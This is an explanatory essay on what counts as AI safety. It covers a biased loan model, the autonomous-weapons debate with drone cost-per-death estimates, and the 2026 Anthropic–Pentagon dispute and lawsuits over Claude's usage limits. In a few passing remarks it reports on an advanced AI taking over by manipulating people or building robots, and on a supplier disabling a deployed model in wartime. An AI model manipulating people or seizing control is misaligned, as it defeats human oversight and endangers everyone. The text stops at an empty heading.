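The bank only wanted to find people who repay, so the 200 extra refusals are an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition. They also resemble the broken vase, because the model is rewarded only for predicting repayment and its reward takes no account of anything else, including whom it turns away. Yet the paper lists fairness as a related problem. In nearly the same case, ETO assumes that the designers of credit-scoring software do not intend illegal discrimination, so it counts research on preventing such discrimination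 as AI safety research. A paper on how to equalise the two approval rates would qualify, but one arguing about whether equal rates are fair probably would not.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can cause accidental harm while doing its assigned task well, so the model need not have malfunctioned. If a prejudiced manager had chosen postcodes to keep one group out, the same 200 people would have lost their loans, but the case would be misuse. The bank might also have noticed the gap during testing and launched the model anyway. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed this kind of negligence between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought "accident" could cover it, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

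Suppose a lender uses a model that would refuse 200 loan applicants. Whether the model counts as autonomous depends on office procedure. If it sends out the refusals itself, it is autonomous. If it shows a score to a loan officer, it is a tool, and Amodei and colleagues would expect it to do less harm. But an officer who always follows the score will refuse the same 200 people.

The model falls outside the Bletchley agenda because it can only score loans and is not general-purpose. If the bank used a general-purpose chatbot to assess the applications, the same discrimination would fall within the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*.

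The harm's limited severity is another reason not to count it. A refused applicant can lose a house or a business, but nothing in the example threatens civilisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention accidental algorithmic bias as a risk that individual companies can suitably deal with. The problem would be more structural if every bank bought the same model, because refused applicants would have nowhere else to apply.

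Finally, many people outside AI safety already work on lending discrimination. The United States has had a law against it since 1974, and the ethics field has studied biased algorithms for years. This gives funders a sensible reason to spend money elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the harm falls outside AI safety.

The model meets the criterion for intent but fails three others, and there is no stable answer on whether it meets the one for autonomy. A safety researcher might therefore ignore the model for several reasons unrelated to agency.

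### What researchers profess and what they apply

Almost none of the definitions in the table require harm to be severe, yet many people associate AI safety with catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer an explanation based on philosophers' distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative one, which governs how they apply a word. They argue that the manifest concept of AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. In practice, people in the field often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

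For the manifest concept, they cite *Concrete Problems*, CSET, the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article refers to preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", but also calls the field "particularly concerned with existential risks". A widely read paper by Hendrycks and colleagues similarly starts from making machine learning more beneficial, then adds an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Dalrymple and colleagues describe "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems could threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. Some authors use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, as Samuel Bowman did in a 2022 guide to the field.

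The quotations show a pattern, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected them and did not count how often researchers write this way. They also did not examine rejected papers or grant applications, which would show the operative concept in use. An "emphasis" on long-term risks is compatible with welcoming other topics. The professed concept is also slightly narrower than they suggest. *Concrete Problems* and CSET both cover only unintended behaviour, which excludes a government deliberately using AI to persecute people.

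Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He introduced the subject in 2020 by describing a worry about "autonomous artificially intelligent agents" that are much more intelligent than humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat this as evidence of a focus on catastrophe, but it could equally be evidence of a focus on agents or on very general intelligence. A researcher who worries about a machine with all three features will pass over the bank's model without having to decide which missing feature is the reason.

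Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how some writers narrow AI safety by discipline rather than by severity of harm. These writers treat it as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Used as a boundary, this definition could easily include tests of the bank's model, but it would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license powerful models. A researcher concerned only with catastrophe would draw nearly the opposite boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad concept over both, though their preference doesn't show whether people use it.

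### How people learn the narrower concept

People usually enter a field through its community rather than by reading its definitions. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how a community with shared values and methods formed around AI safety, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and takes a job building language models. By then the student has learned which problems the community considers important, and has colleagues who agree.

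Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work, exists by its own account "foremost" because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. *Building the field of AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends recruiting and training people as a way of "reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI". It credits BlueDot Impact, a small team that runs courses, with helping thousands of people learn about the subject and look for jobs in it. Little in the guide's description of its purpose suggests that it is meant for people who want to prevent discriminatory lending.

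Forecasting narrows the subject through its choice of questions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, held a contest for essays on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries, and *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* puts the prize money at $225,000 for six winners. The organisers wanted to hear why they might be wrong, and gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a tournament on existential risk. Entrants could win by arguing that catastrophe was unlikely, but even a good essay on the bank's model would not have answered either question.

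Ahmed and colleagues conclude that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". That result depends partly on whom they studied. They set out to describe a community built on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), concern for the far future and fear of existential risk, and they left parallel communities aside. Their study is better evidence of how newcomers learn a set of priorities than of what everyone who uses the term "AI safety" means by it. The study also makes it hard to separate a narrow idea of the field from a funder's preference for certain problems. Either would have produced the same evidence, because the funder that paid for the essays had chosen the question.

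## Why did many safety researchers leave autonomous weapons to others?

A loitering munition can pick out a vehicle and attack it without human approval. If it kills the people its owner wanted dead, it has not malfunctioned. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) would count the result as an accident only if the munition hit somebody else. A field that worried about machines acting alone might otherwise have claimed autonomous weapons first.

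Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, became a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against them too. But many of their colleagues left the subject to human rights groups and diplomats.

### From toy guns to swarms

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch, which had investigated atrocities by humans for more than four decades, emailed Russell to ask him to support a campaign to ban killer robots. The request puzzled him, as he recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The email raised the possibility that a robot would shoot children who were playing with toy guns. Russell suggested starting with a rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

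If an autonomous weapon shot a child after mistaking a toy gun for a real one, that would be an accident in the safety field's sense. A 2013 United Nations report warned of similar mistakes involving civilians. In 2014 governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Stuart Russell now thinks the emphasis on mistaken targets was a strategic error.

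In 2015 Russell went to Geneva to explain autonomy to diplomats, and compared a weapon with a chess program. A programmer writes the code, but the program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and chooses on its own which piece to take. A weapon likewise picks its target from its camera images, which the operator could not have known at launch. Russell writes that there is "no mystery, no evil intent, no self-awareness" in this. He was separating autonomy from volition, which journalists rarely did. They illustrated the subject with robots from the *Terminator* films, in which a computer network becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity. Russell thought this made people dismiss the weapons as science fiction and believe the danger was that machines would hate humans.

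The diplomats also wanted to know whether anyone could build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had said it might take 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". An autonomous weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because an army can accept one that works 80% of the time and send three. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

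The American and British delegations argued that autonomous weapons would spare civilians by targeting more accurately. Russell replied that this holds only if armies use the new weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more precise. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none needs a human supervisor, their owner could send them all at once, with instructions to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city.

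Every drone in that scenario does what its owner programmed it to do. Russell had moved the argument from accidents to deliberate mass killing, which gave governments a better reason to sign a treaty. But safety researchers had less reason to get involved, because their field was defined by its focus on accidents.

Russell hoped to persuade the great powers that a ban was in their own interest, as American scientists had done with biological weapons. The scientists wrote to President Johnson in 1966, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced the weapons, convinced that they would make the United States less secure. Russell's talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

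In July 2015 Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers signed it, including almost all the field's leaders, along with nearly 27,000 other people. Two years later he worked with filmmakers on *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute helped fund. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny killer quadcopter to an audience, and unknown attackers use swarms of them against the US Congress and university students. Millions of people watched it, and many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the executive's sales pitch was real. At the film's premiere in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction that was 25 or 30 years away.

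Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, a drone whose current version is the size of a dinner plate. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell notes that somebody deliberately attacked soldiers in full retreat, rather than mistaking civilians for combatants. Such an attack breaks the rule that force must serve a military need.

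### Effective altruists disagree

The letter showed that AI researchers disliked autonomous weapons, but signing it took little effort. Many people in the safety field were also effective altruists, who decide what to work on by asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. In 2017, after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the UN for a ban, Kyle Bogosian argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement should not help push for one. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit and was starting work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, but said this had not changed the views in the post.

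A common objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine has no moral agency and so should not decide who dies. Bogosian answered that soldiers don't deliberate much either. In an artillery strike, an officer reports an enemy position, an observer requests fire, a direction centre checks for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crews fire at the coordinates they receive. Nobody in this chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thought an engineer could take the blame for a machine in the same way.

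Another worry was that governments would start more wars if they risked only machines. If civilians make up half of all war deaths, as Bogosian assumed, replacing every soldier with a robot would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. In an undergraduate paper, Bogosian had calculated that total casualties would rise only if governments valued the difference between losing people and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the whole cost of war. Governments may or may not value it that highly. In any case, remotely piloted vehicles keep soldiers out of danger just as well as autonomous ones, so banning only autonomous weapons would have little effect on how readily governments fight.

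Bogosian also doubted that a campaign could work. Arms control seemed to succeed only with weapons that were not vital to national security, and activists would not stop countries that were afraid of falling behind. Bogosian thought safety-minded people would do better to help armies test their systems, since no one would face stricter demands for reliability than the builders of lethal machines.

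A reader replied that autonomous weapons could become the cheapest form of terrorism, or even of mass destruction. Bogosian pointed out that a bullet costs 25 cents. The answer was that most of the cost of shooting someone is labour, which autonomy removes. The exchange also covered whether military AI would make it harder for states to share information about safety. Bogosian thought it would not, since secrecy about warships has not made cruise liners less safe.

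In November 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the opposite case in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Aguirre had a "strong impression" that parts of the effective altruism movement were sceptical about the subject, but had never seen anyone argue for that view in detail or in writing, although Bogosian's sceptical post had been on the same forum for three years.

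Aguirre argued, in part, that governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI. Both involve rivalry between states, secrecy and the possible loss of human control, and in both a country that fears coming second will neglect safety. The danger from either technology comes first from its incompetence and later from its competence. Most AI researchers and most of the public opposed the weapons, and few companies yet made money from them, so if governments could not agree here, it was hard to see how they would agree about something more valuable. Aguirre would have allowed automatic defences against missiles, and the first candidates for prohibition were weapons designed to kill people individually.

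The most persistent critic in the comments was probably Bogosian, who argued that a ban would lose the chance to practise building such systems responsibly and questioned whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre thought the biological weapons treaty was a better comparison, and that plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems would remain to practise on. Bogosian suggested starting with easier subjects, such as civilian AI or internet connectivity. Aguirre answered that an agreement on something armies don't care about would prove little.

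A person could accept the rehearsal argument and care about autonomous weapons only because of their bearing on AGI. Aguirre's other two arguments concern the harm the weapons themselves might do.

### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army to command. With guns or tanks, the number of deaths grows roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. To show that small drones could break this link, he estimated what they would cost:

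1. A factory could plausibly make each drone for $100, since it is little more than a microdrone, a bullet and some smartphone parts.
2. Delivery doubles the cost, to $200.
3. Half the drones succeed, so each death takes two of them and costs $400.

At that price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people, but a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a country must first spend billions on development. The drones would also leave the city standing and let their owner choose victims by uniform or ethnic group. Aguirre thought these advantages made the drones much more likely to be used.

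The same critic disputed Aguirre's assumptions, arguing that a $100 microdrone flies only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Most people are also indoors or in vehicles at any time, and would stay there once the explosions began. With a $1,000 drone and one success in ten, Aguirre's formula gives $20,000 per death, or $2 billion for 100,000 deaths, so a swarm is no longer cheap compared with a warhead. Aguirre replied that the critic was speculating too, and was assuming that attackers would not improve their drones. Aguirre also cited the Kargu in response to the critic's claim that nobody seemed to be developing anything like the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

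Killing 100,000 people would be an atrocity on the scale of Hiroshima, but many safety researchers were chiefly concerned with human extinction. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* estimates the cost of killing everyone, rounding the world's population up to 10 billion and allowing one drone per person. Small camera drones then cost about $30 each, so the total would be $300 billion before delivery. Turchin thought a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion, so the price would have to fall to $10 per drone. At Aguirre's figure of $400 a death, the total would be $4 trillion, or 40 times Turchin's limit. So although drones would be a cheap weapon against a city, exterminating humanity with them would cost far more than Turchin thought a superpower would spend.

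Turchin set other conditions besides price. Defences would have to lag behind the drones, and great powers would have to stockpile swarms as strategic weapons against civilians, probably in a new world war. AGI would also have to arrive late enough for cheap drones to come first. Turchin put the chance of all this happening at 1 percent, and anyone who expected AGI soon would put it lower. Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

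Aguirre's argument about escalation gave much larger numbers. Armies want their own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. So when autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its machines unpredictable and too fast for humans to follow, which leaves little chance to de-escalate. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it can happen even if every weapon works as its designers intended.

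Aguirre estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in the first year, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, they would add between 500,000 and about 150 million expected deaths. The critic preferred middle values of 4 billion deaths and a 10% chance, which put the total expected toll of nuclear war at 400 million. By comparison, wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades.

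On the critic's own figures, the weapons would cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to just above 10.016%, a relative increase of about 0.16% (650,000 divided by 400 million). The critic conceded that escalation mattered more than some of the direct effects, but thought the weapons might make escalation less likely, because governments can more easily forgive the loss of machines than the deaths of soldiers. Nobody had good enough evidence to detect a change that small, or even to be certain whether the weapons would raise or lower the risk.

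*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 position paper by Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, made a similar case without relying on AGI. They generously assumed that autonomous weapons would obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even so, leaders who lose fewer of their own people can go to war with less political opposition, and rivals can slide into small conflicts that grow. Better weapons increase both risks, so engineers can't solve the problem by improving the machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead asked for policies such as keeping a significant number of human soldiers on the battlefield.

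They also doubted that militaries would maintain a clear distinction between tools and agents. Militaries reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop". That phrase used to imply hands-on remote control, but it increasingly describes a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

### Separate rules for military AI

Lawmakers have also treated military AI separately. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own security and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption does not depend on whether a system acts alone, so it covers both software that advises an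 officer on targets and a drone that attacks by itself. If a police force borrows either of them, the Act applies.

Aguirre had complained about this pattern in 2020. International bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tended to deliberately leave out military issues because countries agree more easily without them. But a dangerous race to build AGI would center on national power, which these bodies avoided discussing.

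Diplomats therefore discuss the weapons elsewhere, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. By December 2021 its members had been talking for eight years, and Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that their review conference that month agreed only to keep talking.

Some participants looked for a compromise outside the official talks. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited supporters and opponents of the weapons to his house. They considered banning only the smallest ones, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding ammunition below 400 grams. A similar rule could prevent the swarms that Russell feared most and still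 let the great powers build autonomous submarines and tanks. He thought it better than nothing, but worried that governments would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

The number of forums has grown since. Discussions of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). REAIM, a separate series of international meetings, deals with responsible military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that experts advising REAIM recommended that no AI program should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The UN also held talks in Geneva on military AI more broadly, where participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment, and that AI errors could cause escalation and needless civilian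 deaths (Arms Control Today, 2026). AI safety researchers would recognise all of these concerns.

In November 2026 the CCW held another review conference, which campaigners had called a last chance. The Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo wanted binding rules drafted within a year. On the first day Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes. The negotiators came out with a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on November 21.

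A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. That was not enough, because the convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons. One campaigner told NPR the result was a "nothing burger", and the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward".

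This outcome fits Bogosian's prediction better than Aguirre's claim that the weapons were the easiest possible win for coordination among military powers. Six years after that claim, those powers had not even agreed to negotiate a treaty. However, the CCW's consensus rule makes it unusually hard to pass anything there. Russell had already expected the campaign to move to the UN General Assembly, where a few opponents can't block a vote.

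### What kept the weapons out?

Agency explains very little of why safety researchers left these weapons to others, since the weapons act alone by definition. None of these writers said the weapons were too much like tools to matter. When agency came up, the campaigners usually raised it, and they treated the weapons' lack of moral agency as a reason to object to them. A legal adviser to the Red Cross told NPR that "you cannot hold a machine accountable" for breaking the law.

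There is little direct evidence that safety researchers rejected the subject. Turchin wrote that some people in AI safety considered autonomous weapons a distraction from superintelligence, but that claim isn't in Bogosian's post, which he cited for it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observed that the weapons had received "comparatively little attention" beside superintelligent AGI, but they were describing the whole debate about AI, not only the safety field. Aguirre sorted the objections he knew of into three classes: the weapons would do good overall, nobody could stop them, or they were "somebody else's problem" and less important than other things. The third comes closest to placing the weapons outside the field, but it is based on priorities rather than on the kind of machine involved.

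A better explanation, at least until 2023, is that the harm from autonomous weapons is intended. Amodei and colleagues had put the weapons under "abuse", outside their main subject. Research on making machines do what their owners want does little to prevent a massacre that the owner wants, and it could even make the weapon work better. But the safety field later took up deliberate harm too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the threats that academics were discussing by 2024: cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AGI. Apart from rogue AGI, these mostly involve somebody who means to do harm, so intent can't explain why autonomous weapons still got little attention.

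The terrorist and the army differ politically, because governments want help against terrorists, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons ask governments to give something up. Aguirre had heard people argue that such a campaign would antagonise the US military and reduce its supporters' influence on other matters. He called the argument pernicious, but did not say how many people believed it or acted on it. It has probably become more persuasive since. In his 2025 National Security Strategy, President Trump vowed that America would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI, and by 2026 Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Politics also explains the exemption in the AI Act and the separate forums, since governments insisted on both.

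The best-documented reasons among effective altruists are scale and tractability. Bogosian and Aguirre agreed that expected deaths were the right measure, but argued about how many there would be and whether a campaign could prevent them. Autonomous weapons also seemed less important when compared with superintelligence. When critics worried that a hostile AI might seize control of military robots, Bogosian replied that a very advanced AI could take over in many other ways, such as manipulating people, using biotechnology or building its own robots. Someone who accepted this reasoning could agree with everything Russell said about swarms and still choose to work on AGI.

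## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon change?

Ten years after co-writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Dario Amodei was running Anthropic, and the US military was using the company's language model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational planning. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued.

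Stuart Russell had campaigned against weapons that other people were building, but the software in the 2026 dispute was a general-purpose model from a company with roots in the safety field.

### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

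In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the two it kept by email from December 4 to March 4. Constantin (2026) reported on the emails for The Next Web after they came out in court on June 30. In one, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department's "principle of all lawful use cases". On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

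Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

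Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic later told the court that full enforcement could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

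Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. Two days earlier, Michael had called the company a "hostile party" in a memo. On the morning of the notice, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits over two labels

Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
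|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit appeals court, three judges |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The other designation |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked all three measures for the time being | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
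| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won on nearly every claim | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to support this. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

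Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law. She rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her March order had not required it to keep using Claude.

The 2018 law has a broader definition of risk, and the Washington judges applied it with more deference to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a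 product so as to "deny" its function, even with good motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic may have no kill switch, but it trains every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon will need them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

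The two courts could reach different conclusions about the security risk because they applied different definitions, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with how Lin read hers. But they did disagree about free speech. Lin took Michael's complaints about the press as direct evidence of retaliation, while the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term.

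The majority's reasoning could affect other developers, because safety researchers commonly train models to refuse some requests. If a model refuses something the Pentagon wants, the majority's definition seems to let the Pentagon call that training a supply-chain risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of late November the court had not agreed, so the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, though the one Lin set aside was not.

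### Three objections to two uses

Anthropic gave different reasons for refusing the two uses. On weapons, its main argument was about accidents. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He feared for American troops as well as civilians. He called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", and he did not call fully autonomous ones wrong in themselves, writing that they might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, much as Bogosian had advised safety-minded people to do in 2017. According to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

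The argument over surveillance was mostly about misuse, since the harm might come from Claude doing the job well. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may reveal little, but a model could combine a person's records into a detailed picture of their life, then do the same for everyone else. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. In the emails he also raised the possibility of an accident, in which Claude collected more information about Americans than its user had intended.

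Amodei made a third argument in an interview with the podcaster Wes Roth. He said that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would refuse an illegal order, and a swarm of autonomous drones has no such soldiers. Someone who gave the drones an illegal order would be misusing them, but the loss of the check on that person is a structural problem in something like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it comes from replacing soldiers, any of whom might refuse, with machines that all obey.

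This argument conflicts with the one about reliability. A swarm that always hit the target its commander chose would solve the problem of accidents, but it would be more useful than an unreliable one to a commander who wanted to break the law. Amodei's public statement mainly made the reliability argument and only hinted at the other, saying that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Reliability is probably the easier objection for a defence official to accept, because it does not suggest that the government might abuse its power.

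Anthropic's limit on weapons closely follows the distinction between tools and agents, which gives the hypothesis some support. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse intelligence and plan operations, leaving people to act, but could not have it select and attack targets on its own. The limit on surveillance counts against the hypothesis, because Anthropic also refused to let Claude compile files on millions of people for an analyst to read, and a program that does this is a tool.

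A limit on full autonomy also does not cover the harm that AI can do in war as a tool. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* quotes Helen Toner, interim executive director of CSET, who worried about officers relying too much on AI while making complicated decisions about fast-moving events from behind monitors. If Claude suggested the wrong building and an officer approved the strike, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have applied.

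### Should a supplier decide?

The Pentagon's best argument was that elected politicians make the laws and command the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. That argument applied whether or not Claude was reliable. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the same case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

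Michael gave two examples. First, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December 4 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for the company to answer. Second, he said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which news reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software. But Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

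Amodei accepted much of the Pentagon's principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. They still disagreed about whether a company could sell to the military on conditions stricter than the law. The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that can interfere in an operation, but much weaker against one that states its limits in advance and offers to leave, because the government can then buy from somebody else.

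The law also permits more than many voters may realise, such as the purchase of personal records. If Congress banned that practice, a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer permit it. The ban would apply to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's contract could restrict only the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### Who backed whom?

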